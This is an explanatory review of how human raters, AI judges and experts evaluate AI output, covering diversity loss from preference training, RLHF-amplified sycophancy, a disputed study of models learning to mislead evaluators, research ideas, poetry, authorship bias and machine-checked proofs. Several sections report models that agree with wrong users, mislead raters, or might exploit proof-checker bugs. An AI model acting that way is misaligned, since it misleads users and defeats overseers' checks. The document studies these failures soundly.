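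These results make it unlikely that raters' typicality bias is the main cause in Olmo 3, but they don't rule out an indirect effect. The example answers came from other AI models, which may have learned raters' preferences in their own training. A GPT model, rather than people, judged some of the pairs used in preference training, so the results don't directly test the effect of human raters.

Some loss of variety is an improvement. A model that gives ten different wrong answers to a sum is more varied than one that always gets it right. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety among the correct answers separately. When they did this, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems, so most of the loss on the programming problems came from removing wrong answers.

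The trade-off is clearest in stories. An AI judge preferred the fully trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But by one measure, 16 stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 from the trained models. A trained model is probably the better choice for someone who wants one story, but if asked for 16, it will produce much the same story several times.

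### Is the loss inevitable?

Two studies of training on example answers seem to disagree about the effect of more data. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) found that models wrote less varied stories as they were trained on more examples. Among the released models it compared, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger models trained to follow instructions generally wrote less varied stories than their smaller counterparts.

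By contrast, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that training models on more human examples brought the variety of their output closer to that of people. They trained four models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, three of the models, when asked the same question twice, typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people did. With enough data, all four came close to the human rate. In a second experiment, which used human solutions to programming problems, some models started out too varied and became less so.

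The likely explanation is that models come to match the variety of their examples. Springer and colleagues used instruction data with a narrow range of content, while the survey answers came from thousands of people who disagreed with one another. If so, models can learn from examples without losing variety, provided the examples are varied enough. Skobelev and colleagues note that distortions built into preference training can persist no matter how much preference data developers collect. More comparisons would give a more precise estimate of what raters prefer, including their typicality bias.

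Changes to training can help keep a model's answers varied. Springer and colleagues added labels for topic and other features to the documents that a base model learned from. In later training, they taught the model to write answers that fit such labels without changing how it chose the labels. On stories, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a model given the usual later training and a base model.

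Users can also recover some variety by changing what they ask for. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. In creative writing, this kind of request made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had the model write a story with blanks for the characters' names, then used a similar request to choose the names, and repetition fell by 89%. Preference training therefore seems to make many answers unlikely without erasing them from the model.

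The method has limits. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several stories at once made them more varied, but still less varied than those from base models. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked a small model for stories it would be unlikely to write, the results were no less predictable than usual. Zhang and colleagues report that more capable models benefit more from the method.

### Do AI judges prefer familiar writing?

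If preference training made AI judges prefer familiar text, each new model trained on their judgments could become more predictable than the last. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Copies from each stage of training wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

The models' writing became more predictable after training. OLMo-2's stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less, as measured with the other family's base model. The models' judgments hardly changed. When they were asked which story was better, their estimated preference for the more predictable one never grew by as much as one percentage point, though the margin of error allows growth of up to about five points for the pairs that differed most.

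Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. Every judge could when asked which was better. When asked which was more creative, both base models still passed, but every trained judge failed, and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time.

This is evidence against the idea that preference training always teaches AI judges to favor predictable writing. It is weaker evidence about human raters, whose choices the study did not examine. The models were also small, and each pair contained stories from different training stages, so the researchers could not fully separate a preference for predictable writing from a preference for the writing of more heavily trained models.

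### When training exploits a rater's mistakes

Typicality bias affects how raters choose between good answers, but raters also approve some wrong ones. A single wrong approval may do little harm. The larger danger is that if raters tend to approve a particular kind of wrong answer, training will lead the model to produce more of it. Raters will then make more mistakes, even though their judgment has not become worse.

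Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Let g be 1 for an answer with this fault and 0 for any other. In the notation used above, training changes the share of faulty answers by

Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / E(exp(r/β)),

where the covariance and the average are over the base model's answers. The share rises exactly when faulty answers have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than the rest. Training can amplify a bias in the reward but does not create it, so Shapira and colleagues look for the source in raters' choices. If a base model almost never agrees with a particular false belief, there is also very little to amplify.

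Raters can be right on average and still make errors that training can exploit. Suppose half of a base model's answers correct a user's mistake and half agree with it. Every correction gets a reward of 1. Of the answers that agree, 99 in 100 get 0 and one in 100 gets 3. Corrections have a far higher average reward (1 versus 0.03), but the highest reward goes to a few answers that agree with the mistake.

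With β = 1, training reduces the share of answers that agree with the mistake from 50% to about 30%. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.25), that share rises to 97%, and nearly all of those answers are the rare kind that raters overrated. A developer who checked the reward model on a random sample of answers could easily conclude that it worked well.

Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favored agreement, and that this preference shifted the trained models' behavior in every setup they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. This fix requires developers to know which fault to look for.

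### More wrong answers accepted

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training a model on human feedback could make people worse at spotting its mistakes. They used two models that were small for their time. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

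The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten, and both earned more for correct judgments. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read, so the readers could not check everything. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after preference training.

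The table shows how often raters accepted wrong answers. For a fair comparison, it covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Change in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
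| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The models' answers were hardly more likely to be correct after training. In the first reading experiment, people's judgments of the trained model were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The evaluators had not become careless, since readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

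Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

A rise in false acceptances does not always mean that training has made a model worse. Suppose a rater approves every right answer and about 5% of wrong ones, and training continues until the model gives only answers that this rater would approve:

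| | Right before training | Wrong but approved | Wrong and rejected | Right after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 1% | 5% | 94% | 17% |
| Easier task | 60% | 2% | 38% | 97% |

In both cases, the model is right more often than before, but the rater now accepts all of its wrong answers, up from about 5%. Few wrong answers remain on the easier task, but on the hard task they make up 83% of all answers. The risk is therefore greatest when right answers are rare, as they may be on work near the limit of a model's ability.

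### A disputed experiment

Wen and colleagues presented their training setup as standard, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the code cut the reading passages to a small fraction of their length during training. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage at all. Training could therefore reward plausible-sounding answers but had almost no way to reward correctness.

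Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment that used general preferences, this time with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near chance (50%). When they kept the newer model but again removed most of the text, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains much of the difference between the two results.

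They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two experiments. The truncation was less severe in the programming task, where the code had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions.

In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defend their setup by replying that developers with limited computing power often cut texts short, and that real raters cannot check a long source for every answer either. The second point reasonably justifies giving the reward model little information, but it does not explain why the model answering the questions could not see the passages. A developer who wanted correct answers would have supplied them.

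People did accept more of these particular models' wrong answers after the models were trained, and that result still stands. The criticism puts in doubt how often ordinary preference training has this effect, and how large the effect is. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, and say this has already happened in deployed systems that learned from users' feedback. Shapira and colleagues cite an account in which OpenAI blamed a model's worsened behavior on giving too much weight to short-term signals of what users liked.

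Wen and colleagues' readers were native English speakers used to this kind of task, but they were not experts on the passages and had only three minutes. The study did not compare evaluators with different levels of skill, so it does not show how much better a specialist with enough time would have done.

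## How well experts judge AI-written research, proposals and literature

In several experiments, specialists judged AI-written work and had time to read it carefully. Two linked studies are the most informative because they followed the same research ideas from proposal to finished paper, which the studies of funders and journals could not do.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

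*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research ideas from an AI system with ideas from specialists in natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. All the ideas were about prompting (improving a model's answers by changing its instructions), because such ideas take few resources to test.

1. Forty-nine researchers each wrote one proposal. They had ten days and earned $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the best five.
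2. An AI system built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a proposal on the same topic as each of theirs. It generated 4,000 candidate ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates, which left only about 200, and ranked the rest.
3. Another AI step rewrote every proposal in the same style, so that the wording would not reveal the source.
4. Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from, and scored them from 1 to 10.

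The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The overall scores, 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones, were too close to show which were better. The human ideas may not have been the specialists' best, since 37 of the 49 specialists thought of theirs on the spot. On average, the specialists ranked their idea in about the top 43% of all the ideas they had worked on.

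The reviewers agreed very little. When the researchers used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with the sorting 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, reviewers of papers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment agreed 66% of the time. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85) and hardly at all with how feasible they thought it was (0.10).

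In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how the ideas worked in practice. They recruited 43 other researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from their preferred topics. People had written 19 of the ideas, and the AI system had generated the other 24. Each recruit spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 reviewers, who again didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers.

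| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, as papers | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, as papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

From proposal to paper, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores than the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. Within each group, proposal scores also poorly predicted paper scores. Among the AI ideas, proposals that scored higher on excitement tended to lead to papers that scored lower on it.

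Some of the fall may be regression to the mean. The 24 AI ideas had scored somewhat above the first study's AI average, while the 19 human ideas had mostly scored slightly below its human average. But even if those gaps were entirely due to luck and then disappeared, more than half of the difference between the two groups' falls would remain on every measure.

Changes the researchers made while carrying out the proposals explain little of the result. They could adjust experimental details but not the proposed method, and reviewers rated the two groups of papers as about equally faithful to the original ideas. Six of the AI proposals had called for people to assess the results, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. The first reviewers of one of these six had been excited about it because it promised to consult native speakers of several languages. Leaving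 out all six did not change the result.

Si and colleagues attribute most of the fall to what the reviewers could see. Reviewers who read only the proposals often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting that would be. Those who read the papers knew whether it had worked, and they also noticed weak comparisons and high computing costs that hardly any of the proposal reviewers had raised. A proposal can score highly by promising a lot, and this AI system seems to have been better than the specialists at writing proposals that did so.

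A funder who had relied on the first set of scores would have favored the AI ideas. Since these did no better in the end, and perhaps worse, many of the extra awards would have been false acceptances. With a fixed budget, those awards would also have displaced some human ideas that deserved the money. Reviewers who haven't seen results can also make the opposite mistake, as in the earlier example where they doubt a surprising idea as a proposal and welcome it as a paper.

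The ideas came from a 2024 model, and AI systems have become far more capable at research since then, so the two studies are better evidence about reviewers than about the ideas AI would propose today. They also cover only one kind of project, in which a plausible method can easily turn out to have no effect.

### Grant proposals written with AI

Reviewers at the big US funding agencies already read many proposals that scientists wrote with AI help. For *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained confidential proposals from two large universities, about 4,100 submitted to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF). They also analyzed public summaries of about 131,000 grants that the two agencies awarded.

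The researchers estimated AI use from word frequencies. They had a model rewrite summaries from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and recorded which words became more or less common. They used these changes to estimate what share of the sentences in each newer summary AI had altered. For most summaries, the estimate was either near zero or around 10% to 15%.

The researchers also measured how distinctive each proposal was. A language model converted each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries about similar research had similar lists. The distinctiveness of proposal x was its average distance from the n projects that the same agency had funded the year before:

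D(x) = (1/n) × Σ (1 − cos θ_xi),

where θ_xi is the angle between the lists for x and for funded project i. The medical school experiment measured intellectual distance with the same cosine. The researchers then ranked the proposals within each agency and year. A proposal at the 20th percentile was closer to the previous year's winners than 80% of the others were.

The main comparisons are between proposals by the same scientist, at the 25th and 75th percentiles of AI use. Among funded projects, those with heavier AI use were less distinctive, by about 4 percentile points at the NIH and 5 at the NSF. Unfunded and pending proposals in the confidential data showed the same pattern. When the researchers had AI rewrite old summaries without changing their content, average distinctiveness stayed almost the same, so the difference seems to lie in the research itself and not only in the wording.

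At the NIH, proposals with more AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding. The resulting projects produced about 5% more papers, but not significantly more papers in the top 5% by citations. At the NSF, AI use was not significantly associated with funding or with the number of papers. The NSF sample was less than half as large, so a similar funding advantage would have been harder to detect.

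In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, published in August 2026, Qian speculates that NIH reviewers may reward safe projects that will reliably yield papers, and that AI helps proposals match that preference. This would be consistent with the NIH's higher renewal rates for very safe research. It would also resemble typicality bias, though grant reviewers may have good reasons to prefer a familiar plan. The study did not test whether the proposals won because they were less distinctive. Clearer writing could also have helped them. Alternatively, scientists may use AI mainly for their more routine projects, in which case AI use would cause neither the lower distinctiveness nor the success.

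The study also doesn't show that the NIH made more mistakes. The AI-assisted projects did not produce fewer papers or clearly worse ones, so there is no sign that the NIH funded many more weak proposals. If it did make more mistakes, it more likely rejected distinctive proposals that deserved funding, and nobody knows what the rejected proposals would have produced. The papers also had only a year or two to appear and gather citations, which is too short to judge unusual work.

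### More papers for the same screeners

AI makes papers faster to write, but people still have to read them. Qian and colleagues cite research that found the number of papers on major preprint sites rose sharply as AI models spread. Researchers post papers on these sites, often before journals have reviewed them, and some sites, such as arXiv, have moderators who screen submissions.

Unless the number of moderators grows as fast as the number of papers, each paper gets less of their time. But false acceptances would increase even if the moderators stayed just as accurate. Suppose a site receives 20,000 papers a month, 10% of them poor. If its moderators catch 80% of the poor papers and never reject a good one, about 2% of the papers they accept will be poor. If another 20,000 papers arrive each month, half of them poor, the share of accepted papers that are poor rises to about 8%.

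A site could limit how many papers each person may submit. This would reduce the load without requiring anyone to judge the work, so it would also delay good papers. A productive scientist who had reached the limit would have to wait to submit even a very good paper. The effect would be similar to the delay after a false rejection, although no evaluator would have made a mistake.

### Poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets

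It is harder to tell whether a reader has misjudged a poem, because no experiment can test it afterwards. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published a widely reported study of poems by ChatGPT-3.5, already an old model by then. They took five poems by each of ten poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot, and asked the model for short poems in each poet's style. For each poet, they used the first five poems it produced, without selecting the best.

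*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), in its review of such experiments, reports that readers who tried to tell AI poems from human ones were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A second group of 696 people rated ten poems each for qualities such as beauty and originality. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalyzed the ratings from the 230 who were told nothing about who wrote the poems. These people rated the quality of the AI poems 5.30 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.18 for the human poems.

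Few of these readers knew much about poetry. About 90% of the people in the first experiment read it a few times a year or less. The computer scientist Ernest Davis read the whole collection and found the AI poems banal and easy to recognize. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) gives a simple rule that classifies a poem as AI-written if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas with one of two common rhyme schemes. The rule sorts about 88% of the poems correctly. Davis devised it after seeing the answers, and a newer model could easily avoid those forms, but it shows that the readers missed a visible difference. They probably expected AI poetry to be strange and human poetry to be clear, when in this collection it was closer to the reverse.

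Whether readers were also wrong about quality depends on whose standard applies. By critics' standards, the high ratings for the AI poems are false acceptances and the low ratings for Dickinson and Eliot are false rejections. By the readers' own standards, the ratings may not be mistakes. Porter and Machery suggest that readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and Davis accepts that such a preference may be perfectly reasonable.

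Readers made similar choices long before AI. In the 1920s, the critic I. A. Richards gave students poems without the authors' names. According to George Orwell's later account, the students praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes and scorned a sonnet by John Donne, whose reputation was then at its height.

Training in the humanities does not seem to be enough to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a poem. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates each read three poems by established poets and three by an AI model that had been through a poetry workshop. They labeled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems as human. They did not judge which poems were better, so the study does not measure false acceptances.

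### What trained writers prefer

Professional training made a large difference to how people judged prose in one experiment. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading US graduate programs in creative writing. The writers and several AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers did not judge their own passages.

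At first, when the models worked from instructions and a few examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human prose, while the general readers preferred the AI's. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports an overlapping analysis in which the trained writers chose the human passage 82.7% of the time.

The researchers then gave ChatGPT further training on each author's complete works. Both groups now preferred the AI passages. When judging writing quality, a trained writer had an estimated 58% chance of choosing the AI passage, and a general reader had an estimated 70% chance.

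One explanation is that the AI's prose had improved, and the experts could tell. The first AI passages contained more clichés, and the experts marked them down for it. Another is that the experts had been penalizing prose they recognized as AI-written and could no longer recognize it. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the first AI passages as AI-written, but only 3% of the later ones. Before the extra training, the higher a passage's score on the detector, the less the experts liked it, and clichés accounted for only about a sixth of that relationship. Both explanations could be partly true.

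The experts also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement on quality was 0.41 for the first passages and 0.67 for the later ones, while the general readers' was about 0.1 for both. The experts had a shared standard, but they came from similar programs, so they could also share blind spots, like the wheat bakers. But they preferred the later AI passages, so they probably weren't simply loyal to their own kind of writing.

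That preference is not clearly a false acceptance either. The human passages were also imitations, written by people with distinctive voices of their own, and no one can tell from a few hundred words whether a writer could sustain a novel. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that many of the writers lost confidence in their own judgment after the researchers told them what they had chosen.

Newer models are harder to rank against each other. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (November 2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories. In each pair, one story came from a model trained to reason at length before answering, such as GPT-5, and the other came from a model without that training, such as GPT-4o.

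The students' agreement averaged 0.07 on a similar scale. When asked which story they preferred overall, two students agreed 51.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers argue that the students were not answering at random, because most consistently favored stories with particular qualities, such as being engaging or authentic. They also point to three pairs of stories on which all seven students agreed. This is weak support, because seven students answering at random would all agree on about one pair in 60.

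The stories in a pair were probably close in quality, and evaluators have trouble agreeing on the order of nearly equal works, as they did at the Norwegian funder Foundation Dam. The low agreement here therefore does not show that readers cannot judge AI writing. An earlier study that used the same criteria on stories that varied much more in quality found moderately reliable ratings. But if current models' stories differ this little, a publisher choosing between them on one reader's advice is choosing almost at random. Its mistakes in both directions would come mostly from noise and matter little.

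An automatic judge made of several AI models scored the reasoning model's story higher in 59 of the 60 pairs, while the students gave those stories only 55% of their votes. The automatic judge's consistency alone does not show that it was the better evaluator.

### The same text with a different author

In most of these experiments, evaluators weren't told who wrote the work. In practice they often know, or think they do. To measure how this affects their judgments, researchers can keep the text the same and change the stated author.

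Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 pieces from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that tells one trivial story in 99 ways. They asked 556 people which of two versions better matched a given style. Some people saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

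| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's version | AI models' choices of GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

If the choices made without labels are the fairest guide to the text, then correct labels led people to wrongly reject some AI passages, and swapped labels led them to wrongly accept some. The labels affected the AI models two and a half times as much as they affected people, so it would help developers who use AI judges to remove authors' names first.

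Part of the effect on people may have come from Queneau's name, since the human label read "by Queneau" rather than "human". The researchers tried neutral labels only on the AI models, where the bias remained. Porter and Machery's poetry experiment has the same weakness, because some readers saw each poem under a poet's name while others were told an AI program wrote it. Chen and colleagues estimate that the poet's name added 0.81 points out of 7, nearly three quarters of the 1.12-point lead that the AI poems had when readers knew nothing about who wrote them.

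Labels do not always matter this much. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two very short stories, labeled as human-written, labeled as AI-written, or unlabeled. They found no difference in average ratings between the three groups. The labels did change how much effort readers thought had gone into the story, and readers who imagined more effort enjoyed it more. People who already liked AI were more willing to recommend the stories labeled as AI-written. Opposite reactions like these can cancel out in an average, and a study of this size could miss a small effect.

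Readers sometimes have good reason to care who wrote something. A reader may value a poem as a record of someone's experience, and the NIH said in 2025 that it would not treat proposals "substantially developed by AI" as an applicant's original work. But when readers are judging only how good the text is, a label saying who wrote it becomes a source of error. The author's identity cannot affect the verdict on a machine-checked proof.

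Hiding the author does not stop people from guessing. In an online test that Chen and colleagues analyzed, more than 11,000 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or an AI, and most then named a favorite. They thought their own favorite was human-made 77% of the time, while other people thought the same pictures were human-made only 55% of the time. The link between favoring a picture and thinking it was human-made was equally strong for AI-made pictures. Believing that a person made a picture may lead people to like it more, or liking it may lead them to believe a person made it. In the poetry experiment, readers rated each poem before guessing its author, and they again gave higher ratings to the poems they thought were human-written.

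Among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made picture as their favorite, and four fifths of that group believed a human had made it.

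## Ways to judge work the evaluator cannot fully follow

Hiding an author's name removes one source of error, but it doesn't help an evaluator who can't follow the work. Most plans for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors assume that checking an answer is easier than producing it. If that is right, people could keep judging AI work for some time after they can no longer do it themselves.

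### Is checking easier than producing?

For some problems, checking a solution is far easier than finding one. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but anyone given them can confirm the answer in a split second.

Computer scientists have a standard model of this difference. A problem belongs to the class P if a computer can solve it quickly, meaning the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It belongs to NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Giant sudoku puzzles are in NP, because checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeats in each row, column and box. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that solving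 them is harder than checking their solutions, but nobody has proved it.

In 2022, Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, gave the ease of checking work as a reason for optimism about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He hoped that AI systems could do much of the alignment research while people checked it. Paul Christiano, who had earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, argues from everyday experience that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and that people can tell that a program is useful to them without being able to write it.

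Peer review supports only part of this argument. Reviewers spend far less time on a paper than its authors did, but their judgments can be inaccurate. At NeurIPS, a second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that the computer-science model assumes what it is supposed to show, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Many things people want have no easy check. One of Wentworth's examples is a portable air conditioner with a single hose, which blows indoor air out of the window and so draws warm air in through gaps elsewhere in the house. Buyers feel the cold air from the machine but may never notice the warm air coming in.

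Wentworth also points out that checking can be harder than producing. Anyone who can program can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. Christiano replies that a checker who can't tell whether a program stops can send it back and ask for one that obviously does.

That reply works well if a plainer solution exists. If none exists, sending the work back is a false rejection. A Go coach who followed this rule would have rejected AlphaGo's move 37. The rule also fails when work looks plain but has a hidden flaw. If a program misbehaves on one input in a million, a checker who tries 1,000 random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of noticing. An honest programmer's mistakes will often turn up in ordinary use, but someone who wants to deceive the checker can choose where to put the flaw.

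Both sides accept that only some work is easy to check. They disagree about how much important work is easy to check, and the answer depends partly on what help the checker has.

### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a computer can do nearly all of the checking. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that mathematicians leave it to software such as Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify.

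On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It had about 17 million lines, so reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) The communities used four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean:

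1. The formal statement has to match the theorem that mathematicians had in mind. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
2. The code has to compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The code has to prove that exact statement. Two independent programs compared the theorem at the end of the proof with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
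4. The proof has to be valid. Several separately written checkers accepted every step.

Only the first test requires a person to understand any mathematics, and it concerns a tiny part of the code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the project, shows that two of the project's 175,187 files contain the whole claim. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit it.

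Small slips in a statement can change its meaning. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a, b, c and n are natural numbers, n is at least 3, and aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. It looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This slip would do little harm, since no proof of a false statement would compile. A slip that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous. If the statement also required a, b and c to be odd, it would be true and a schoolchild could prove it, because aⁿ + bⁿ would be even and cⁿ would be odd.

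Some formal statements are themselves very long. One statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena reports having met no one who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that they are right. The proof is good evidence if most mistakes in the definitions would have made the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem easier to prove.

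Readers can also assume that a proof covers more than it does. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, while its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily have assumed that it did.

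The checkers can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike in errors found in Lean's core and other checkers in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such an error instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had seen no system do this unless asked. Breitner responded by writing a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. This checker was one of those that accepted the Riemann proof.

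Mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before most of them could follow the proof. Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted one of the proof's two versions on November 25. It has about 76,000 lines, which would take 21 hours to read at one line per second. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein, who checked both versions, describes an unfinished guide for human readers. The guide's second draft has 265 pages and still relies on thirteen intermediate claims that it does not prove.

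Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem, which Anthropic released on December 2, was much easier to read. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a kind of space with lengths and angles, must map some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space into itself. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. The paper is five pages long, according to Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026), an article in the Russian technology press, and it passed a machine check.

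Someone still had to read the formal statement closely, because mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class, and a proof about those would only have repeated an old result. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) confirmed that the Lean statement concerned Hilbert spaces, and three checkers accepted the proof.

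The two proofs are equally certain, but a specialist can read one in an afternoon and has to take the other largely on trust. Outside mathematics, the hardest part is often stating what needs to be proved. A customer who wants a program with no security holes would first have to define a security hole precisely, which could take as much work as writing the program.

### Judging research by its results

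When nobody can write down what a correct answer looks like, an evaluator can sometimes try the work and measure what happens. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built *TasteVal* to do this for one part of scientific judgment, the choice of experiments. They run an AI model's experiments rather than asking experts whether the experiments look promising.

The test has eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. In each, the model works as follows:

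1. It reads the task and describes an experiment in words. It can't write or run the code itself.
2. A second AI model, the same one for every participant, writes the code, runs the experiment on a single processor and reports the results.
3. The first model interprets the results and designs the next experiment. It continues until it has used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours have passed.
4. The researchers score its final solution on data that it has never seen.

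Because everyone uses the same coder, a participant can't win just by programming better. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coder and under the same limits but without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted, so the human standard is harder to beat than a typical expert's performance.

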